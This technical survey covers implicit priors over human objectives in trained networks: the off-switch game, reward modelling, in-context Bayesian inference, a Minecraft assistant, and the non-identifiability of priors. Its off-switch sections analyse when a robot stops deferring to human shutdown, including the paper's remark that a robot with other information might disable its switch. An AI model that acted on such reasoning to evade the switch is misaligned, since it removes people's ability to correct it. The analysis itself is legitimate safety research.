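# Implicit priors over human objectives in trained neural networks

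## The off-switch game and the prior it assumes

A trained neural network has an implicit prior over human objectives when it behaves, or predicts, as if it held a probability distribution over what people want, although nobody wrote that distribution down. For example, some people who ask a chat assistant to "clean up this folder" want the files deleted, and others want them sorted. An assistant that deletes the files without asking acts as if deletion were the more likely goal. Statisticians call such probabilities a prior because they are in place before any evidence about the particular person comes in.

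Interest in such priors comes largely from an AI safety result in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper analyses a game between a person and a robot with an off switch, and shows that the robot gains by leaving the final decision to the person as long as it is uncertain what the person wants. In the game, a designer can choose that uncertainty. Engineers who train a neural network choose its data, its architecture (the layout of the network) and its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its weights), but they don't choose a prior over what people want. Whether the result carries over to trained networks therefore depends on what the proof assumes about the prior.

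### Objectives, evidence and assistance games

Let θ (theta) stand for the objective, meaning what a person wants from the assistant, treated as the hidden parameter of a reward function that assigns a number to every outcome. The prior P(θ) gives the probability of each possible objective before the person has done anything. To learn from what the person does, the assistant also needs a human model, which statisticians call a likelihood. It is written P(action | θ) and gives the probability of each action if θ were the objective. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the likelihood of the observed action, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, the assistant's updated belief about the objective.

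Suppose 90% of people who ask for a clean folder want files deleted, and a user making this request adds that the disk is nearly full. If 40% of those who want deletion would mention the disk, compared with 10% of the others, the probability that this user wants deletion rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.01), or about 97%. If both groups were equally likely to mention it, the probability would stay at 90%. So the same behaviour can be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on the human model.

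In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Only the human observes θ, but both know the prior from which it is drawn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition.

In their example, a robot helps someone make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person with θ = 0.52 who worked alone would make two paperclips. But if all values of θ are equally likely at the start, two paperclips would lead the robot to make 90 more, for a total value of about 48. Making one of each leads the robot to make 50 of each, for a total value of 51. The person does slightly worse at first in order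 to be understood, which works only because the robot interprets the action using a matching human model and a known prior.

Later work keeps the prior as part of the definition. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Here θ is the finished house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The prior is a data set of houses, from which each round of training draws a goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) likewise assume that both players know the starting distribution. They give a block-building example in which a lopsided distribution leaves the person no move that prevents the wrong structure.

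### Acting, waiting and switching off

The off-switch game is an assistance game reduced to a single decision. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U but cannot specify it for the robot, which has only a belief about U, represented as a probability distribution. The robot moves first and can act immediately without consulting the human, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed, yielding U, or switches it off, yielding 0.

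Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to defer, Δ, as the expected value of waiting minus that of the best option that does not involve asking. If the human is rational, she lets the action go ahead when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise, so waiting pays U or 0, whichever is larger:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E stands for the average under the robot's belief. This average is E[U] = G − L, where G is the expected gain from cases where the action helps and L is the expected loss from cases where it harms. When G exceeds L, a robot that could not ask would act, so waiting spares the human the losses L. When L exceeds G, it would switch itself off, so waiting recovers the gains G. Hence Δ is the smaller of G and L. This gives Theorem 1 of the paper, which states that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and is strictly positive whenever the belief gives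 some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot's expected benefit from waiting is therefore positive even when it is 99% sure of its plan.

In the usual theory of sequential decisions, uncertainty about the reward does not affect behaviour if the agent cannot learn more about the reward, because an agent that replaces the whole distribution with its mean will act the same way. The off switch lets the agent learn more, since a press is evidence that U is negative. A trained system therefore has the incentive to defer only if it is uncertain about U and treats the human's choice as information about U.

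How much spread? For a belief in the shape of a normal distribution with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form:

Δ = σ φ(μ/σ) − μ Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. Take μ = 1. With a standard deviation of 2 the robot gives the action a 31% chance of being harmful, and Δ is about 0.40. At 1 the chance of harm is 16% and Δ falls to 0.08. At 0.5 the chance is about 2% and Δ is 0.004. Theorem 1 still holds in the last case, but the advantage of asking is only about 0.4% of the action's expected worth, and almost any cost of asking would cancel it. If the robot is completely certain, Δ is zero with a rational human and negative with anyone less reliable.

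### When people make mistakes

A rational human is a strong assumption, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax it with a noisily rational one, who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets the action proceed with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she never errs; as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. For a normal belief, Theorem 2 then gives

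Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

E[π′(U)] is the average slope of the human's policy, or how much more likely she is to allow an action as it gets better for her. Multiplied by the variance σ², it measures the value of what the robot can learn from her choice. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. Multiplied by |μ|, it is the expected loss if her interventions were unrelated to the merits of the action. The robot waits when the value of learning exceeds this loss.

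With the mean still at 1 and β = 1, the human wrongly stops an action worth +1 in about 27% of cases. If the standard deviation is 2, the value of learning is 0.56 and the loss from overruling is 0.35, so Δ is +0.21 and the robot waits. If the standard deviation is 1 and the human is unchanged, the value of learning falls to 0.18 and the loss to 0.30, so Δ is −0.13 and the robot acts without asking.

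This is sometimes desirable. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it is fairly clear what the car should do and the toddler cannot judge whether the car is doing it. But the same calculation applies to an adult whom a machine wrongly models as a toddler. And if the robot treats the human's choice as random and unrelated to U, waiting yields a mixture of U and 0, which is never better than the better of acting and switching off, so the robot has no incentive to defer however wide its prior is.

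The normal distribution is a convenience, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped it. They allow any belief over U and describe the human by the chance that she picks the better of her two options. For any such belief, they show, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics:

- the probability that the action is good for the human, p₊ (so 1 − p₊ that it is bad)
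- the average gain when it is good, e₊
- the average loss when it is bad, e₋ (a negative number)
- the probability that she decides correctly when it is good, r₊
- the probability that she decides correctly when it is bad, r₋

Acting is worth p₊e₊ + (1 − p₊)e₋. Waiting is worth p₊r₊e₊ + (1 − p₊)(1 − r₋)e₋, where the second term comes from harmful actions she mistakenly allows. The robot compares both values with zero.

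Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this treats a fallible human as someone who sometimes minimises her own utility, which is an odd picture of a person. The objection has little force when there are only two options, since any mistake is then a choice of the worse one. A more important restriction is that the products r₊e₊ and (1 − r₋)e₋ are correct only if, among good actions and among bad ones, mistakes are no rarer when the stakes are high. A noisily rational human makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are high, so for her the five numbers understate the value of waiting.

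### Where the game's prior comes from

In the basic game, the robot's belief about U equals the distribution from which the game draws U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more concrete example when they discuss design. A designer programs a robot for a customer she has not met. She knows how U varies across the customer base, for instance from market research, and this distribution is the prior. Each customer also gives the robot a noisy indication of her own U. The designer tells the robot how noisy to assume the indication is, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the prior.

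She can therefore make the robot more deferential by programming it to treat what customers tell it as very unreliable, which keeps its belief wide and raises Δ. But in the simulations, the average value the robot produces peaks when the spread of its belief equals the spread of the true posterior, which follows from the real noise. Making the robot more deferential than that reduces the average value.

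In the basic game with a rational human, the extra width would be harmless, because waiting is never worse than acting. It does harm when people err, or when the robot must choose which of several actions to propose, since a robot that discounts what customers tell it will often propose the wrong one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude in Remark 2 that an agent that is overconfident in its estimates of value will be hard to correct, and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

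The advice to get the spread of the prior right therefore assumes that someone knows the right spread and has a place to enter it. Benavoli and colleagues re-prove the off-switch result by assuming that the prior is common knowledge between the players, an assumption they say is unlikely to hold in real applications. "The Off-Switch Game" also notes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U in its model, and that a robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide.

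### The folder, in numbers

The request to clean up a folder fits the game closely. Suppose 90% of the users who make it want files deleted and 10% do not. Deleting is worth +1 to the 90% and −9 to the 10%, who lose files they needed. Doing nothing is worth 0 to everyone. Asking subtracts 0.1 for the small annoyance, and the assistant then does what the user wants.

Deleting without asking has an expected gain of 0.9 and an expected loss of 0.9, so its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. That is no better than ignoring the request, even though nine in ten users want the deletion. Asking first avoids the expected loss, which makes the incentive to defer 0.9 before the 0.1 deduction for asking. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.8.

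The conclusion holds even if users often answer incorrectly. If they answer correctly with probability p, asking is worth 1.8p − 1, which is positive when p is above about 56%. But Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot with no uncertainty never asks if asking carries any penalty, even when the human is perfectly rational. The calculation above assumed the assistant had the correct figure of 90%, which a designer might supply from a survey of users.

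### Reward models and preference fine-tuning

Developers train today's chat assistants in stages, rather than by writing down a prior and solving an assistance game. After a language model has learned to predict text, and then to follow instructions, developers commonly adjust it using human judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers then train a reward model to give the picked answers higher scores than the rejected ones. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number.

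The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. With r(A) and r(B) as the scores of two answers,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has the same form as the model of the noisily rational human in Theorem 2, with the difference in scores in place of U and β set to 1. Reward modelling therefore contains an explicit human model but no explicit prior, at least in the basic recipe, which fits one set of scores and keeps no distribution over alternatives.

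Suppose that annotators compare a reply that deletes the folder with one that leaves it alone, and that they prefer deletion nine to one, as the users do. The fitted score for deletion will be 2.2 higher. But under the payoffs above, the two replies have the same average value, because one user in ten loses nine times what each of the others gains. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much, and pooling comparisons from many people makes this problem worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons yield a single score shaped by who was sampled and by the loss function, not a neutral human preference.

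Preference fine-tuning uses these judgements to change the language model itself. In RLHF, the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The objective usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which also helps preserve whatever that model assumed about users. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another version, direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Lambert says preference fine-tuning largely changes a model's style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Laidlaw and colleagues criticise RLHF for not encouraging a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals. They argue that it discourages clarifying questions because it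 rewards single answers that annotators rate highly.

Benavoli and colleagues used simulations to test whether a robot still defers to a human when it keeps only a single best estimate of the human's utility function. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew a random utility function for a simulated human, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and had a robot infer the function and then act, do nothing or defer. They computed the robot's belief in four ways. Three represented uncertainty, and the robots' decisions differed little between them. The fourth kept only the most probable function, and that robot never deferred. They equate the fourth method with a neural network, which is fair for a reward model that outputs one number per answer. It is less clearly fair for a language model, which outputs a probability for every possible next word. Those probabilities could reflect uncertainty about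 what a request means, even if no engineer designed them to.

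## What it means for a network to have a prior

Whether a language model's word probabilities amount to a prior over what users want depends on what "prior" means. Researchers use the word for at least four things, which the folder example separates:

- The training distribution is the mix of objectives among the people or tasks behind the training data. If 90% of the users in the data wanted deletion, it is 90/10.
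- The implicit prior, as far as predictions reveal it, is the distribution that a trained network's outputs imply before it has any evidence about the user at hand. It may also be 90/10, but it could be 99/1.
- The inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and optimiser to settle on some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. It matters most for requests that the data do not cover.
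- The ascribed prior is the distribution that an observer attributes to a network to make sense of its actions. Someone who sees an assistant delete files without asking might ascribe a prior of 99/1 to it, although other combinations of prior and payoffs would explain the same act.

A network's implicit prior is distinct from the distribution of its training data, but a common way of training networks makes the two match, at least in the ideal case.

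### How a training distribution becomes a prior

Consider a network that reads a history h, meaning everything the user has said and done so far, and outputs a probability q(θ | h) for each possible objective. Each training step draws an objective from the training distribution p(θ), draws a history from the training likelihood p(h | θ), and penalises the network by −log q(θ | h). This penalty, the log loss, is zero if the network gave the true objective a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For any given history, the average penalty has two parts:

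average loss = H(p(θ | h)) + KL(p(θ | h) ‖ q(θ | h))

The entropy H measures how much uncertainty about θ remains after reading h, and no network can reduce it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the network's output is from the true conditional distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore outputs

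q(θ | h) = p(θ) p(h | θ) / Σ p(θ′) p(h | θ′)

where the sum runs over all objectives θ′. This is the posterior under the training prior and the training likelihood, so the network ends up applying Bayes' rule, although the rule appears nowhere in the training code. If the history carries no information about the objective, the formula returns p(θ) itself.

Suppose every user in the training data types the same request, "clean up this folder", and 90% of them want deletion. A network that gives deletion a 90% probability has an average log loss of 0.325. At 99% the loss rises to 0.470, because the network is penalized much more heavily for the 10% of users who want something else, and at 50% it is 0.693. If training instead scored only whether the network's top guess was right, an output of 100% would do as well as 90%.

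Now suppose a firm installs this network, and only 60% of its staff want deletion. They type the same four words, so the network still outputs 90%. Its average loss on them is 0.984, whereas an output of 60% would give 0.673. Even a network that always output 50% would do better, at 0.693.

Further evidence helps, but the network still starts from the wrong prior. If an employee adds that the disk is nearly full, the network's probability of deletion rises to 97%, as in the earlier calculation, but the correct figure for this firm is 86%. The network started at odds of 9 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, so its odds stay six times too high however much the user says. Someone who wants the files sorted must give two hints, each favouring sorting by four to one, before the network's probability of deletion falls below half, whereas one hint would be enough with the right prior.

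### Networks trained on a chosen prior

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) used this property of log loss in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* to train prior-data fitted networks. These networks use the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and learn entirely from artificial data. A program draws a task, such as a random smooth curve, from a prior, generates data points from it and hides some of the values. The network learns to predict the hidden values from the rest by minimizing log loss across many such tasks. The ideal output is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions under all possible tasks, weighting each task by its posterior probability.

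They tested the method on Gaussian processes, a standard family of distributions over smooth curves for which the exact answer is known. The network's averages and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones for data sets of up to 2,000 examples. When they also made the settings of the Gaussian process uncertain, there was no exact formula, but the network came closer to the correct predictions than two standard approximations did and ran more than 200 times faster. The proof covers only data sets that the prior could have produced. For other data sets, the output depends on the network's inductive bias.

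Here the designer still chooses the prior, but by writing a sampling program instead of a formula. Nobody writes such a program for the users of a chat assistant. The equivalent is the people who happened to write the web pages and example conversations in the training data.

A real network only approximates the ideal one, so the prior it has acquired may differ from the one in the data. Its first prediction isn't enough to identify that prior, but predictions over longer sequences can distinguish priors that initially give the same answer. Suppose one network implies that 90% of users always want deletion and 10% never do, while another implies that every user wants deletion nine times out of ten. Both predict deletion with 90% probability at the first request. After a user refuses deletion once, the first network's prediction drops to 0%, while the second's stays at 90%.

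Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use such sequences to recover the prior. They trained a transformer on strings of zeros and ones, drawing the probability of a one for each string uniformly between 0 and 1. They then had the network generate many long strings from an empty prompt and computed the share of ones in each. These shares are samples from the network's implicit prior, and they closely followed the uniform distribution used in training. When they started the network with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the shares closely followed the exact Bayesian posterior.

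A network's implicit prior can fail to match its training distribution when training uses a limited set of tasks. The network could treat those tasks as the only possible ones, which is optimal for its training distribution, or as samples from a broader family. Earlier experiments found that transformers switch to treating them as samples from the broader family as the number of training tasks grows, even though memorising the set would give a lower loss. With an intermediate number of tasks, they first generalise and later specialise in the training set. Aswadi and colleagues reproduced both effects while measuring the distribution over tasks directly. The implicit prior can therefore be wider than the training distribution, and it can change during training while the data stay the same.

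### In-context learning as inference

Language models are trained to predict words, without labels for a user's objective. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a similar argument still applies to them. The paper seeks to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

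In their theory, each training document has a hidden concept θ, drawn from a prior, that governs how the text develops. A short biography, for instance, goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Predicting the next word well requires inferring the concept from the words so far. A prompt that lists names with nationalities is evidence for the biography concept, and with enough examples the posterior concentrates on it.

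Prompts do not look like training documents, because a list of examples jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, as long as each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps destroy. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prior gives some weight to the right concept.

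They tested the theory on an artificial language. Each word depends on an entity (such as a person) and a property (such as nationality), which together determine a cell in a ten-by-ten table of words. The entity changes slowly and the property quickly, and the concept is the set of probabilities for moving from one property to the next. There were five equally likely concepts, and the training data consisted of 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million words. They then prompted the trained networks with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 words each and counted how often the top prediction for the last word was correct.

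Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With the smallest vocabulary and the longest prompts, a 4-layer transformer reached 60% and a 16-layer one reached 85%. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, reached 96%, although its loss on ordinary text was slightly higher than the 16-layer transformer's (1.35 against 1.33). Loss on the training text is therefore a poor guide to how well a network infers the hidden concept.

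This ability depended on the training data. Transformers trained on a single concept, or on random sequences that contained every possible transition, did not learn from examples in the prompt. A transformer trained on all five concepts failed when the prompts came from five new ones. This fits the Bayesian account, because evidence cannot raise the probability of something that the prior rules out.

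The folder example works the same way. Suppose half the training data come from offices where 90% of staff want deletion and half from offices where 60% do, and the history includes colleagues' requests. The ideal network starts by predicting a 75% chance that a user wants deletion. After seeing two colleagues who wanted files sorted, it assigns 94% probability to being in a 60% office and lowers its prediction to 62%. No amount of evidence would bring the prediction below 60%, even in an office where nobody wants deletion, because no office in the training data has a lower rate.

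*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that Xie and colleagues did not prove their result for arbitrary natural-language prompts. It also distinguishes the claim that a network's predictions about a hidden task approximate Bayesian predictions from the claim that training is a Bayesian update over the network's weights. The first can be true without the second, and only the first matters for a prior over human objectives.

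### Whether language models update like Bayesians

Xie and colleagues found that rearranging the same four examples in a prompt changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. This fits poorly with the Bayesian account, because the order of independent examples carries no information about the task, and a model that treated the examples as independent would ignore their order.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) test a related requirement, the martingale property, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In their example, 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial have reported whether their headache went away. A language model could predict patient 51's result directly, or it could first make up results for other patients, add them to its input and then predict. The made-up results add no information about the drug, so on average they should leave the prediction unchanged.

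A Bayesian predictor meets this requirement exactly. If 35 of the 50 patients recovered and all recovery rates were equally likely beforehand, the predicted chance that the next patient recovers is 36/52, or 69.2%. If the model generates a recovery and adds it to the data, the prediction rises to 69.8%. If it generates a failure, the prediction falls to 67.9%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 69.2% again. Falck and colleagues call a violation an "introspective hallucination" because the model changes its prediction using only its own output.

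The property also affects whether a prior exists at all. When it holds, a theorem guarantees that there is a hidden quantity θ and a distribution over it such that averaging over the distribution gives exactly the model's predictions. Without the property, there may be no such distribution.

One study tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral on simulated data and compared their statistics with the range that a Bayesian model would produce. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models stayed within that range when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model tested departed from Bayesian behaviour in at least one setting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test about symptoms and diseases written in ordinary language. GPT-3 did better on coin flips than its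 two successors, possibly because OpenAI had fine-tuned those to follow instructions.

Any approximation is likely to fail sometimes over long sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. An odd starting prior alone doesn't explain the failures, because the data dominate after 50 flips. Falck and colleagues found that switching to a very different prior for the comparison barely changed the acceptable range. So the fault lies in the updating, or in how the models generate data.

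*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. In tests with biased coins, language models often started from a biased prior but then broadly followed Bayesian updates, so the errors came mainly from the starting point. Evidence in the prompt also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. The two results conflict less than one would expect from the titles, because Gupta and colleagues supplied the flips, while the worst failures in the martingale tests appeared when models generated long continuations from their own output.

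Later work treats coherence as a property a model may or may not have. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) concludes that transformers can learn to predict like Bayesians, but that this depends on the training environment and is not inherent in the architecture. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the martingale tests and proposes a way to stabilise a language model's predictions so that they correspond to a distribution over a hidden θ.

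Suppose an assistant gives deletion a 90% probability when it answers immediately, but 95% on average after writing out imagined earlier messages from the user. The incentive to defer, Δ, would then have two values, nothing in the model would determine which is correct, and no single distribution would underlie its behaviour. But over short exchanges the coin-flip results are close to what a Bayesian model would produce, so there the word "prior" describes something real, the starting point that evidence then shifts. It is safest to speak of the prior of a particular model for a particular kind of prompt and length of conversation. These tests used coins, numbers and symptoms, and none measured beliefs about what a person wants.

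### A learned prior over houses

The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues shows the whole process most clearly, because its objectives are explicit and one part of the network predicts them. The objectives are houses from CraftAssist, a data set for which volunteers built any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank many of these to fit a small grid and set some aside for testing. In training, only a simulated human can see the goal house. There are too many possible houses for anyone to write down a probability for each.

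They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a network directly towards actions that earn reward, but it barely worked. An assistant that does not know the plan usually places the wrong block, so from the early rewards it mainly learned to build almost nothing. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. Its network has four outputs, or heads, which choose actions, estimate future reward, predict the human's next action, and predict the goal. A planning procedure uses the predictions to simulate what would follow from each possible action.

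The goal head is trained with log loss, so the derivation above applies to it. Ideally, its output would be the posterior under the distribution of training houses, given what the human has built so far. The head gives a separate distribution over ten block types for each grid position, so it can represent that a wall block is either wood or stone, but not that the whole wall must be one material. These separate distributions are enough for planning one action at a time, because the reward for placing a block depends only on whether that block matches the house.

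In practice the goal head overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently. The published settings suggest that this happened because the network's training memory is small. It holds about 1,000 steps from each of 256 parallel games, and a game can last 1,500 steps, so it probably covers only a few hundred houses at a time. The derivation assumes a loss averaged over the whole training distribution, but the network minimises its loss on this moving window, so its implicit prior drifts towards the latest houses even though the data set never changes.

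Laidlaw and colleagues countered this with an extra loss term that penalises the KL divergence between the head's current prediction for a stored history and its prediction when that history was first recorded. The term's weight grows during training. Without the term, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, and the simulated human needed 167 actions instead of 154. The error margins on the two percentages are about five points each and overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

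The posterior also depends on the human model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Those that assumed people build near-optimally predicted real people's actions very badly and produced the worst assistants. The model they chose combines imitation of recorded players with some planning. The recordings covered only 18 games by five people, but the simulated player built at roughly the speed of real ones.

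They then compared the assistant with two others trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, much as a language model predicts text. The other started from that predictor and learned to imitate an expert human helper, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Each worked with the simulated human on 1,000 houses not in the training set.

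| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The predictor must also have learned regularities in what people build, or it could not predict their actions. But it has no separate estimate of the goal to plan with, and it builds only when it is confident of the human's next move. An implicit prior in a network's predictions may therefore be of little help to the person the network assists.

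Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others of the same kind.

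However, the researchers assigned each participant a house from the test set, which comes from the same collection as the training houses. This shows that the learned prior extends to new houses from the population it was trained on. The study did not test participants who wanted to build something other than a house, such as a bridge. They would have been in the same position as the staff at the 60/40 firm.

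## Why behaviour does not reveal the prior

An assistant that deletes a folder without asking may have been sure the user wanted the files gone, or it may have treated their loss as minor. Watching more of its choices doesn't show which, because an assistant that maximises expected utility behaves identically under many different priors, each paired with its own payoffs.

### The proof

Let p(θ) be the assistant's prior, P(h | θ) its human model, and u(a, θ) the value it assigns to action a if the objective is θ. After a history h, it ranks actions by their expected utility:

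V(a | h) = (1 / P(h)) × Σ p(θ) P(h | θ) u(a, θ)

The sum runs over all objectives, and P(h) is the overall probability of the history. Now choose any positive weight w(θ) for each objective and build a second assistant with

p̃(θ) = w(θ) p(θ) / Z and ũ(a, θ) = u(a, θ) / w(θ)

where Z is the sum of w(θ) p(θ), which makes the new probabilities add up to one. In every term of the second assistant's sum, the weight in the prior cancels the weight in the utility. What remains is

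Ṽ(a | h) = V(a | h) × P(h) / (Z P̃(h))

where P̃(h) is the probability of the history under the new prior. The factor on the right is positive and does not depend on the action, so both assistants rank all actions in the same order.

The two assistants still act alike after seeing evidence, because evidence affects their choices only through P(h | θ), which they share. They also ask questions in the same situations, because the value of asking is a sum over objectives and possible replies, and the weights cancel in each term of that sum too.

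Behaviour reveals at most the product of the prior p(θ) and the utility u(a, θ), up to a common factor. If an assistant ignores an objective regardless of the evidence, it may assign that objective zero prior probability, or it may place no value on satisfying it.

### Two assistants and one folder

In the folder example, an assistant with a 90/10 prior values deletion at +1 for users who want it and −9 for those who do not. Multiplying the two prior probabilities by weights of 5/9 and 5, and dividing the payoffs by the same weights, gives a 50/50 prior and payoffs of +1.8 and −1.8. The annoyance of a question, originally 0.1 for everyone, becomes 0.18 for users who want deletion and 0.02 for the others.

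Suppose the user then gives two hints, first that the disk is nearly full and then that the files are years old. As in the earlier calculation, a user who wants deletion is four times as likely to give each hint as one who does not.

| Evidence so far | 90/10 assistant: chance of deletion | Value of deleting / asking | 50/50 assistant: chance of deletion | Value of deleting / asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
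| Request only | 90% | 0 / 0.80 | 50% | 0 / 0.80 |
| One hint | 97% | 0.73 / 0.87 | 80% | 1.08 / 1.29 |
| Two hints | 99% | 0.93 / 0.89 | 94% | 1.59 / 1.52 |

Two assistants both ask at first, still ask after one hint, and delete after two. One is nearly sure what the user wants but gives the rare mistake heavy weight. The other starts out undecided and weighs both kinds of user equally. Their values differ by a factor of 1.48 after one hint and 1.71 after two, but an observer sees only their choices, which are the same.

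### State-dependent utility

Decision theorists have long known this problem from studying people. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives a person's probabilities from her choices between bets, assuming that a prize is worth the same to her in every state of the world. Robert Aumann questioned this assumption in letters to Savage, using an example that *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts.

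A woman's husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She would pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Someone who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases will infer that she gives recovery a 90% chance. In fact she gives it 10%, but a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers and they can spend it together. Paying her for accurate forecasts doesn't reveal her belief either. Under a standard scoring rule, which pays more the closer her forecast comes to the outcome, she would expect the payment to be worth most to her if she reported 90%.

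Savage conceded in his reply that "the problem is serious" and said he would live with it until something better turned up. Most later solutions collect more than ordinary choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds the preferences a person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. For example, the woman could say which policy she would buy if the chance of recovery were one half. Her answer would reveal her utilities, and her real choices would then reveal her probabilities. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that this system depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so it does not guarantee a unique answer. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) sets out a related approach that adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose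 outcomes are pairs of a state and a prize.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

The proof above holds the human model fixed. Without that restriction the ambiguity is far worse, and it affects the assistant's own inferences about people. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

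A user who answers "yes" when an assistant offers to delete a folder may want the files gone and answer sensibly. She may have no preference and press "yes" by habit. Or she may want to keep the files but reliably pick the option she likes least. Even if we knew what she would do in every situation, we could not tell from her behaviour alone which explanation is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude the strange ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, which sets an approximate minimum length. Some strange explanations are barely longer than this. One example is a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. A realistic account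 of human biases is longer. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner in an explanation also gives another of about the same length with opposite goals.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" limits its result to "reasonable" programming languages, because program length depends on the language and one can invent a language in which the realistic account of a person's behaviour is the shortest. It concludes that learning what people want requires normative assumptions, such as assumptions about how people err, that cannot be derived from observation alone. The Bradley-Terry formula in reward modelling is one such assumption.

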